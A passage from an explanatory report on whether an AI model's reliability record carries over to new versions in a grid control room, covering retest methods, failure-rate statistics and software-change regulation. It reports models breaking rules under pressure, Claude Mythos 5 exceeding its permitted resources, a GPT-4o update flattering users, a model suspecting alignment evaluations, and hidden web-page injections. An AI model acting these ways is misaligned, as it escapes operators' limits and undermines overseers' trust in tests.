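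Some failures concern format. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some models added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, or wrapped data in an extra layer. A program that reads the model's output may reject or misread such an answer. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, although the researchers had not changed the model. They suspected that the vendor had changed it without notice, but with so few trials the difference could have been ordinary variation.

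### Following rules under pressure

Before a model can act without approval, it also has to stay within its limits under pressure. Kang and colleagues tested this with 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Some scenarios were urgent, and in others a manager asked for a shortcut. Each model had the same rules, role description and memories of having resisted pressure. The experiment replaced one maker's model with another's, so it was a larger change than most version upgrades.

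Before each scenario, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and in every run it expressed a strong commitment to the rules. After the scenario and a follow-up challenge, Gemma 4 chose a permitted option 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. Gemma's lead over DeepSeek was barely outside the margin of error, but all three models clearly fell short of their stated commitment. Asking a new version whether it will follow the switching rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will.

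The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and made no detectable difference to the other two models. A utility that relied on similar instructions to keep one model within its limits could not assume that they would restrain the next one. Adding a reminder that the agent's values had survived the change of model made no clear difference.

Safety-relevant behaviour can also change sharply between versions of one vendor's model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted resources in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, made behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused sensitive questions more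 often, which could be good or bad depending on the user. A control room would need to check that a more cautious version still answers legitimate questions, such as how an attacker might disable a relay.

Further training for one purpose can make a model worse at other tasks. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes training an agent that uses websites, partly to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The researchers also tested it on 150 ordinary tasks without attacks. Each update in the first stage of training improved results on 23 to 28 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21. The final update, for robustness, turned 48 of 450 attempts from bad to good and 33 from good to bad. A utility could hardly refuse an update that protects its model from attackers, but it would still need to retest the model on its normal work.

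Reducing the precision of a model's stored numbers seems less disruptive than some other updates. *Alteron* (2026) compared text classifiers with new versions that developers had made by retraining them, using them to train a smaller model, or reducing their precision. In 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 came from lower precision. This is reassuring about one common change to serving software, but text classifiers are much simpler than the models a control room would use for advice.

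### What a retest can miss

The most obvious gap in testing on logged requests is rare cases. If a particular emergency accounts for one request in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 logged requests has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. The new version could then fail every time in that emergency and still get a perfect score. The utility can add rare cases by hand, but only those that somebody has thought of. To claim very high reliability, it would also need far more failure-free cases than most logs contain.

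Random variation also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are borderline, and the old version gets each of them right half the time. If the utility runs that version twice, about 25 requests will go from right to wrong, a negative flip rate of 2.5% even though nothing has changed. The utility should therefore compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one, as Kang and colleagues did.

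Running each version once can also hide real changes. For Llama, Cacioli found that single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. A quarter of the changes they did detect were within the range of random variation. He estimated that three runs per question would be enough for fairly consistent measurements on his test.

Grading is another source of error. People can't check thousands of answers after every update, so developers often use a second AI model as a judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared such judges with software tests on 20 pairs of coding agents and 250 repair tasks. In eight of 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the software tests could not establish. The judges were also more likely to accept a failed repair if it came from a more capable agent, perhaps because its mistakes looked more convincing.

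Correcting both versions' scores for the judge's errors, as measured on the old version, can make the comparison worse. Suppose both versions get 60% of outage reviews right, and the judge accepts 80% of correct reviews from either version. It also accepts 30% of the old version's wrong reviews, but 40% of the new version's, because they are better written. The judge then accepts 60% of the old version's reviews and 64% of the new version's, a false improvement of 4 points. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives 60% and 68%, which doubles the false improvement to 8 points.

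The usual correction subtracts the 30% from the new version's score and divides by the difference between 80% and 30%:

(0.64 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.68

The false improvement has doubled to 8 points. In Li's coding data, correcting the judges using results from the old version increased the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. People would also have to grade a sample of the new version's answers.

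The test itself may contain mistakes. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reran a benchmark of 100 data-processing tasks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model passed 46 of the 203 checks on the finished data, compared with 2 for an older model. After the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark, the newer model passed 66. Two full runs, each with a different agent program, took more than three days and cost over $635. That is cheap for a utility, but the cost of repeatedly running a much larger test for every new version would add up, and someone would have to maintain the answer key.

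Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean the model behaved well only because of the test. But if suspicion does affect its behaviour, it may break rules more often in real use than in tests, and the gap may vary between versions. Repeating the same test would not solve this. Replaying real requests in their usual format might make the test harder to recognise, but real logs contain few dangerous requests, and invented ones may look artificial.

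### Reducing negative flips

The most direct methods change how developers train the new model. Normally, training reduces a single measure of error, L. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

total loss = L + λD

D measures the new model's errors only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those errors matter. A larger λ makes the new model more compatible with the old one. In experiments on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could make the new model noticeably less accurate.

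Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one had classified correctly. This cut the negative flip rate between two networks of the same design from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's overall error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters. The extra computing could be impractical for a large language model.

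In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on, called an adapter, to make an updated language model more consistent with the old one on a particular task. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summaries. A 40% reduction would still leave 12 of the 20 flips in the example of 1,000 outage requests. Another method, mentioned in *RAGFlip*'s (2026) review of earlier work, averages the weights of the old and new models. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) protected an image classifier's performance on categories it had already learned, but found that this could make it worse at newly added ones.

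All these methods need access to the model's weights or training. A utility could use some of them on an open-weight model. With a closed model, it would have to ask the vendor to apply them, and the vendor has thousands of other customers and little reason to preserve the answers its model already gets right for one control room.

A utility can run both versions without access to the weights. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, they often lost about as many correct answers from the new model as they recovered from the old one. Only one of the three cases they singled out had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

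Sending every disagreement to a person is safer but takes more work. In the example of 1,000 requests, if each answer is yes or no, the versions disagree on 60, made up of the 40 corrections and the 20 negative flips. A reviewer who judged all 60 correctly would remove every negative flip and keep every correction. The 20 requests that both versions get wrong would still go unnoticed. The utility would also have to pay for two models, and could compare them only until the vendor withdrew the old one.

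## How far one version's record counts as evidence about the next

If a model version handles thousands of cases without a failure, the utility has good evidence that the version's failure rate is low. After n independent, representative cases with no failures, the utility can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

The rule follows from the probability that a system failing on a fraction p of cases gets through n cases without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure of 3,000 cases for 95% confidence, and 4,600 for 99%.

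At ten cases a day, 3,000 cases take 300 days. If the vendor replaces the version after 90 days, the utility has only 900 cases. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 300. One failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the utility then needs about 1,700 more clean cases to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the previous version handled 3,000 cases without a failure, and its replacement has now handled 900. The utility might count each old case as a quarter of a new one. That adds 750 cases, for a total of 1,650 and a bound of 1 in 550. Other choices give very different results:

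| Credit for each old case | Cases counted | 95% bound on the new version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1 in 300 |
| 25% | 1,650 | 1 in 550 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 3,900 | 1 in 1,300 |

The new version and its own record are the same in every row. If the utility required a bound of 1 in 1,000 before letting a model act alone, the decision would depend entirely on whether the utility chose a credit above or below 70%, so it would need a good reason for that choice.

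### Conditions for the 3/n rule

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote for engineers who want to use operating records to show that software is reliable enough for a safety system. They warn that the arithmetic works only if future cases follow the same distribution as past ones, the chance of failure stays constant, and someone notices every failure. The software must also start each case with nothing left over from earlier ones that could affect its answer.

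An example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. One customer's record may never include that combination. If another customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

A language model in a control room would have trouble meeting most of these conditions. If reviewers notice only half of its mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. If the cases come in groups of ten nearly identical requests, the utility has only about 300 independent cases and a bound of 1 in 100. An agent that keeps notes between cases also doesn't start each one afresh.

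According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if an assessor can't rule out that the tests resemble one another, a longer clean record can eventually reduce confidence in the system. This is because an unreliable system can also produce a very long clean record if all its tests are alike. The problem goes away if the assessor has some confidence that the system contains no faults. Such confidence may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but not for a large language model.

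Some engineers reject operating records altogether. In a 2013 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, one participant argued that hours of operation have no bearing on software safety, because software doesn't wear out and a hidden fault can stay hidden for a thousand hours or a million if the operating environment never triggers it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that software faults are there from the start, but argue that a failure rate is still meaningful because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. The objection does hold for inputs that the record doesn't contain, so a year without an ice storm is no evidence about how a model handles one.

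### The limits of testing

Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim about future reliability. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without a failure. To expect a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to see a billion such hours first or have very strong reasons for confidence beforehand.

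Butler and Finelli, both NASA engineers, calculated how long it would take to test the reliability of an aircraft's flight-control system. If the system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

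A utility may need far less reliability than that. If limits enforced outside the model kept its mistakes from doing serious harm, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be good enough, and many routine tasks could supply the 3,000 cases needed to show it. For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

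### Proven in use

Engineers already have formal rules for relying on a product's past performance. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, lets them use some existing components as "proven in use". The second of the standard's four safety integrity levels requires a safety function that acts on demand to fail less than once in 100 demands, and the third requires less than once in 1,000.

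IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets the rules for software, but only for levels 1 and 2. The engineer must document the combinations of inputs, sequences and timing that the software will meet in its new use, and show that they occurred with the same relative frequency in its old use. The hardware must also be identical, including the processor and memory.

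The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence a user needs, including the device's hours in use, failure data that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, proof that the application is clearly comparable, and records of firmware revisions. Cristal Standards (2026) adds that the design must not have changed significantly during the period the record covers.

Proven in use therefore allows a product's record to count when the same product moves to a new job, but not when the product is redesigned. A language model would probably fail the test even without a new version, because nobody can list all of its possible inputs. Moving the same weights to different processors would also break the hardware condition.

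### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem a utility faces when a vendor releases a new model. An old system, A, has been in service for years. A new system, B, will do the same job in the same environment, and its assessor thinks it is probably better than A. Each system has an unknown probability of failing on a randomly chosen demand.

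The assessor starts with some confidence in A's reliability, for example 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and with confidence c that B fails no more often than A. B then passes n tests, which are independent of one another and typical of real use.

These two beliefs don't specify, for example, how bad B would be if it turned out to be worse than A. The researchers therefore considered every detailed set of beliefs that fits these two, and found the one that gives B the highest expected failure rate after the tests. An assessor who holds the two beliefs can be sure that B's expected failure rate is no higher than that.

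In the simplest version, the assessor knows A's failure rate exactly. If that rate is p, the worst case for B before any tests is

1 − (1 − p) × c

With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, the result is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that B is worse than A and, if it is worse, B could in the worst case fail every time.

A few tests rule that out. If the assessor is 99% sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that B is no worse, B's worst-case probability of failure on a demand starts at about 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten clean tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. But it can never fall below 0.1%, however many tests B passes, because A may fail exactly once in 1,000 demands and B may be no better. This holds even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A.

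If confidence in B is high enough, the assessor can remove this floor by giving A some chance of having no faults, but as before, this is not realistic for a language model. Otherwise the assessor must specify how likely each possible failure rate is for A. In the paper's main example of this, A has an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. An assessor who started with no opinion would reach roughly that belief after A had handled 1,000 cases without a failure.

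The table gives the worst-case expected failure rate for B. The last row was calculated separately, leaving out A and treating every failure rate for B as equally likely before the tests.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | After 1,000 clean tests of B | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,490 | 1 in 3,830 | 1 in 7,410 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 25,500 |
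| 100% (slightly different beliefs about A) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,250 | 1 in 38,000 |
| A ignored | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

These are average failure rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% bounds from the 3/n rule, but they suggest how much credit an old record might deserve. With 90% confidence and 1,000 clean tests, B's rate is 1 in 1,490. Without A's record, B would need about 1,490 clean tests to reach that rate, so A's 1,000 old cases count for about 490 new ones, a credit of roughly half. With 99% confidence, the credit is about 86%.

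The credit shrinks as B builds its own record, so A's record is most useful when B has few tests of its own. After 10,000 tests, the assessor who is 90% confident gets 1 in 3,830, which is worse than the figure for ignoring A. This is because the 10% doubt about B always stays in the worst-case method, while the last row starts from a more generous assumption.

Littlewood and colleagues show that giving B full credit for A's clean cases, by adding them to B's own, is too optimistic even when B is certain to be no worse than A. After 100,000 clean tests, full credit would put B's failure rate at about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is 1 in 38,000. The worst-case rate is higher because A may be poor, and B may have improved just enough to pass the tests while still failing fairly often.

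Doubt about B can also make A's record not worth using. With 90% confidence, B needs 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. A conventional test that ignores A supports the same rate, at 99% confidence, after 40,394 clean tests. The two methods support different kinds of claim, but a utility in this position might reasonably choose the conventional test.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a more recent study, found a similar limit for self-driving vehicles. It considers a vehicle that moves to new operating conditions that its assessors believe are probably no harder than the old ones. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle was 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised confidence to about 90%, where it levelled off.

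Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no real assessment in which anyone had quantified c, although the result depends heavily on it. A utility might base c on the old version's record, a comparison of the two versions, or the vendor's history.

### The predecessor's record

The old version's record is most useful when the utility knows exactly what changed. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers adding a safety check to a system and leaving the rest alone. The new system should handle some cases that the old one got wrong, and the main risk is a mistake in the design of the check. A utility could make this argument if it kept its model weights and added a program that blocked any switching action not on an approved list. Most of the old record would still apply, much as it does after an in-kind replacement of a relay.

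The argument is much weaker when the vendor retrains the model, because retraining can affect any answer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. They also cite evidence that some large programs stop getting more reliable after a long history of fixes, because each new fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

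A long record can also mislead if conditions change, whether or not the software does. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. Littlewood and colleagues cite it as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new conditions would be no more demanding. Ariane 5 flew a different path, its guidance software couldn't handle one of the resulting values, and the rocket was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. A utility that moved an experienced model from reviewing planned outages to handling storm damage would be making a similar assumption.

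### Measured similarity between versions

A utility can also run both versions on the same cases and measure how often they differ. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails, or where the old one was right and the new one is wrong (a negative flip). This gives a simple limit:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

Suppose the old version has 3,000 clean cases. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The utility then sends 30,000 other requests to both versions, and they give the same answer every time, so they probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's failure rate below about 1 in 900. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the utility can be at least 90% confident in the total.

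This method's advantage is that nobody needs to know the correct answers to the 30,000 requests. California's grid operator, which receives more than 500 new generation requests a day, would collect that many in two months. A utility that receives ten a day would need more than eight years.

In practice, two versions rarely agree so closely. If they disagreed on 2% of the requests, the limit on the new version's failure rate would rise to about 1 in 48. The utility could lower it again by having experts judge the 600 disagreements. If the new version's answer was acceptable in every case, there would be no negative flips and the limit of 1 in 900 would hold again.

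The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect flaws the versions share. For example, both versions might trust an outdated limit in an operating procedure and approve the same unsafe request. Because their answers match, the comparison would miss that the new version had repeated the old one's mistake. This is a real risk because two versions from one vendor probably share much of their training data. The comparison also covers only the kinds of request in the sample.

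Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure similarity well enough to argue that a new product will be reliable because it resembles an old one. An assessor would have to measure how similar the problems, development methods and finished programs were, and no convincing measure existed. A utility can count disagreements on its own requests, although this is a narrower approach.

If the utility knows the correct answers to the old version's 3,000 cases, it can do better by running them through the new version. If the new version gets them all right, it has its own clean record of 3,000 cases, perhaps within hours, and the utility doesn't have to count the old version's record as evidence. For a task such as approving or rejecting an outage request, the old cases may be more useful than the old version's record.

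This works less well for an agent that takes a series of actions. Once the new version acts differently from the old one, the log can't show how the grid would have responded, so the utility needs a simulator. The 3,000 cases also lose their value as statistical evidence if the utility rewrites the prompt until the new version passes them all, because the system has then been fitted to the test. The utility should hold back some cases until it has finished its changes. It should also withhold them from the vendor, who might otherwise train the next version on them.

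### The developer's record

A vendor may have a long history of good releases. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much this is worth. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight good releases, the next one has a 90% chance of also being good. To reach 99%, the vendor would need 98 good releases in a row. At one new version every two months, roughly Anthropic's pace for its Opus models in 2026, this would take about 16 years.

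The formula also assumes that the utility knows whether each earlier release succeeded. If success means a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the utility needs about 3,000 cases without a failure for each of the eight releases, and few utilities would have that many.

The evidence is better when a developer publishes results across many updates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied 51 months of Waymo's tests on public roads, during which the company kept updating its software. They applied reliability growth models to the occasions when a human driver took over. These models use the trend in past failures to estimate how reliable the current version is.

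Such models can work well for modest targets, and Littlewood and Strigini found that they often gave accurate predictions, provided that the conditions of use stayed the same. But most assume that each change fixes a known fault, or that occasional setbacks average out. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. To reach the reliability needed for flight control, though, the developers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

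A vendor's good record is also a poor guide when the vendor changes its training method. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was trained with a reward that earlier versions had not used, so their record was little evidence of its effects. More generally, the US National Academies say in a report on dependable software that a developer with an excellent process can still produce a seriously flawed program.

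The vendor's record is still of some use in setting c. If each of the last eight updates was no worse than its predecessor on the utility's own tests, the formula gives 90% confidence that the next will be no worse. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, 90% confidence was enough for a credit of about half when both versions had around 1,000 clean cases. The utility should lower c if the vendor announces a new training method or doesn't say how it trained the model.

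### The case for starting from nothing

The simplest policy is to give the old record no credit. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving cars safer, takes this view of road testing. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives a similar figure. Waymo had driven 20 million miles at the time, and any change to the code would invalidate even that evidence.

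A fresh start has practical advantages for a utility. Nobody has to defend a figure for c, and a vendor can't use a good model's record to obtain authority for a poor one. The policy also protects against the worst outcome, in which the old record hides a serious new flaw in a retrained model.

But ignoring the old version's record throws away information. If a vendor renamed a model and changed nothing else, it would make no sense to discard what the utility had learned about it. Small changes to the software around a model are close to this case. The results from Littlewood and colleagues also show that an old record can help substantially when the new version has few cases of its own, provided the utility has good reason to think the new version is no worse.

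Starting again also uses up much of a model's service life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 427 days. A utility with ten cases a day would have needed 300 of those days to collect 3,000 cases, leaving 127 in which the model could act alone. The utility might be tempted to keep an old version too long, even if the new one fixed a security weakness.

A utility could instead give the new version a small part of the old one's authority and expand it as the new version handles more cases without problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer limits early use so that a failure would do little harm, and each period of safe operation supports somewhat wider use in the next.

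Whether one version's record carries over to the next matters more for rare tasks than for common ones. With 500 routine requests a day, a new version can handle 3,000 in six days, so starting a new record causes little delay, although six mild days in spring don't represent a whole year. With one serious emergency a month, 3,000 cases would take 250 years. No model version will have a record that large to pass on, so a utility that wanted to let a model act alone in such emergencies would have to justify it some other way.

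## How other regulated fields approve software that keeps changing

Operating records build up too slowly to justify every new version of a model, especially for rare emergencies. Regulators of medical devices, cars, nuclear plants and aircraft have a similar problem with software. They mostly examine the change itself, or the company's way of making changes, and let some changes go ahead without fresh approval. NERC likewise exempts changes to a RAS that are not functional modifications. These regimes differ mainly in which changes they exempt and who decides whether a change qualifies.

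### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Makers generally have to apply again before changing a device significantly. This works for a hip implant, but not for a model that its maker retrains every few months. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) discusses this as "the update problem", in which a regulator must choose between authorising only the version it examined and authorising an algorithm that may go on changing.

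The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without applying again. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to a law firm's briefing, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, the August 2025 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that a plan have the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows.

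The description of modifications lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from a new brand of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same update, and whether updates will install automatically.

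The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance limits in advance, and the developers must not have access to the test data. If an update misses a limit, the maker records the failure. The maker can then release the update only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan and the update passes a repeat test.

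The maker compares each update with both the previous version and the original device. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and each could detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases, five updates could all pass and still leave the device 10 points worse than the one the FDA examined. Comparing every update with the original prevents this, much as the fixed baseline for fault current does in NERC's rules for relays.

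The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and their combined effect.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker release a retrained model if it reduces false alarms and still catches almost as many real emergencies as the original. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the maker has to apply again before it can sell the device for that purpose. A new general-purpose model nearly always has abilities that nobody listed in advance, so a utility with such a plan would also have to prevent staff from gradually starting to use it for new tasks.

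The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the device. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

Most devices are authorised without a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA's list contained 1,614 authorisations of AI devices in total by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

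### An update to a lung-disease test

There is little published evidence on how updates under these change control plans perform. In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, with such a plan. The software reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

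*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under limits set before the test, version 2 had to detect more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. The results also had to rule out, with 95% confidence, a drop of 10 percentage points or more from version 1 on either measure.

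Version 2 met the test for being no worse than version 1. It detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, compared with 86.6%. The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients. Together with the scores, this implies that they disagreed on ten patients, and that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, so the negative flip rate was 0.7%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the study did not establish that version 2 was better.

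The 10-point margin was generous, at about eight of the 83 patients. The study also reused the patients from the trial behind the original authorisation, and Imvaria staff helped write it. Still, the limits, method and results are public, and a utility usually gets less information than that when a vendor releases a new language model.

The software used version 1 instead for the 29 patients who had no lung capacity measurement. Imvaria owns version 1, so it could keep that version as a fallback. A utility that rents a model can keep an old version as a fallback only until the vendor retires it.

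### Devices built on another company's model

Imvaria built both versions of Fibresolve itself, but many newer medical devices depend on a language model from another company, which may change it without asking the device maker. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers this situation among other subjects. The paper is not guidance and doesn't change any policy.

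The device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. For later changes, the FDA is considering options ranging from the maker keeping its own records to the FDA authorising a change before it takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks how makers should detect a vendor's changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls.

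In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a fixed test every night would be enough to catch unexpected changes to a cloud vendor's model. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA has now asked the whole industry about the general problem. It advises device makers to negotiate now with their vendors for fixed versions and notice of changes.

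The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file". A model's vendor would give the FDA confidential information about how it built the model, where the model fails and how much notice it will give of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing the vendor's secrets. The FDA acknowledges that vendors have little reason to take part.

Another proposal is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals and have clinicians review a sample of real answers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the existing rules require retesting when a device's design changes, but a generative model's performance may drift without any such change. Lenz also says the FDA has been reluctant to make this kind of trade in practice, although its guidance for other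 devices already allows it.

How to grade the answers is also unsettled. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change control plans doesn't specify how accurate a language model must be before a maker can use it as a judge. The paper proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge has selected. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time comments closed in October, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

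### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

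For example, a firm selling a control-room tool might document that it will retrain the tool every quarter on new outage records and keep its accuracy at or above a stated level. It could then retrain within those limits without a new assessment. If the firm replaced the underlying language model and had not planned for this, it would have to work out whether the replacement affected the tool's compliance with the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. If it did, the firm would need a new assessment.

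The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The provider generally assesses these systems itself, without an outside body. A tool that only summarises procedures might not count as a safety component, but one that trips lines to protect equipment probably would. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it should be careful about retraining a purchased tool.

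These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, which includes electricity, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

### Cars, nuclear plants and aircraft

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles. It has been in force since January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't take part in this system of vehicle approvals.

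Before a carmaker can get a vehicle type approved, an authority must certify the carmaker's process for managing software updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker works out and records whether it affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. A change to the music player normally doesn't, so the carmaker can release it. A change to the brakes that affects their approved performance has to go back to the authority. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails to install. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then performs badly.

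The US nuclear rule, known as 10 CFR 50.59, gives the decision to the company that operates the plant. The operator has a detailed safety analysis, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed when it licensed the plant. The operator may change equipment or procedures without a licence amendment if the change does not require new technical specifications and does not meet any of eight criteria. For example, it needs an amendment if the change would:

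- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident occurs or how likely safety equipment is to malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those in the safety analysis

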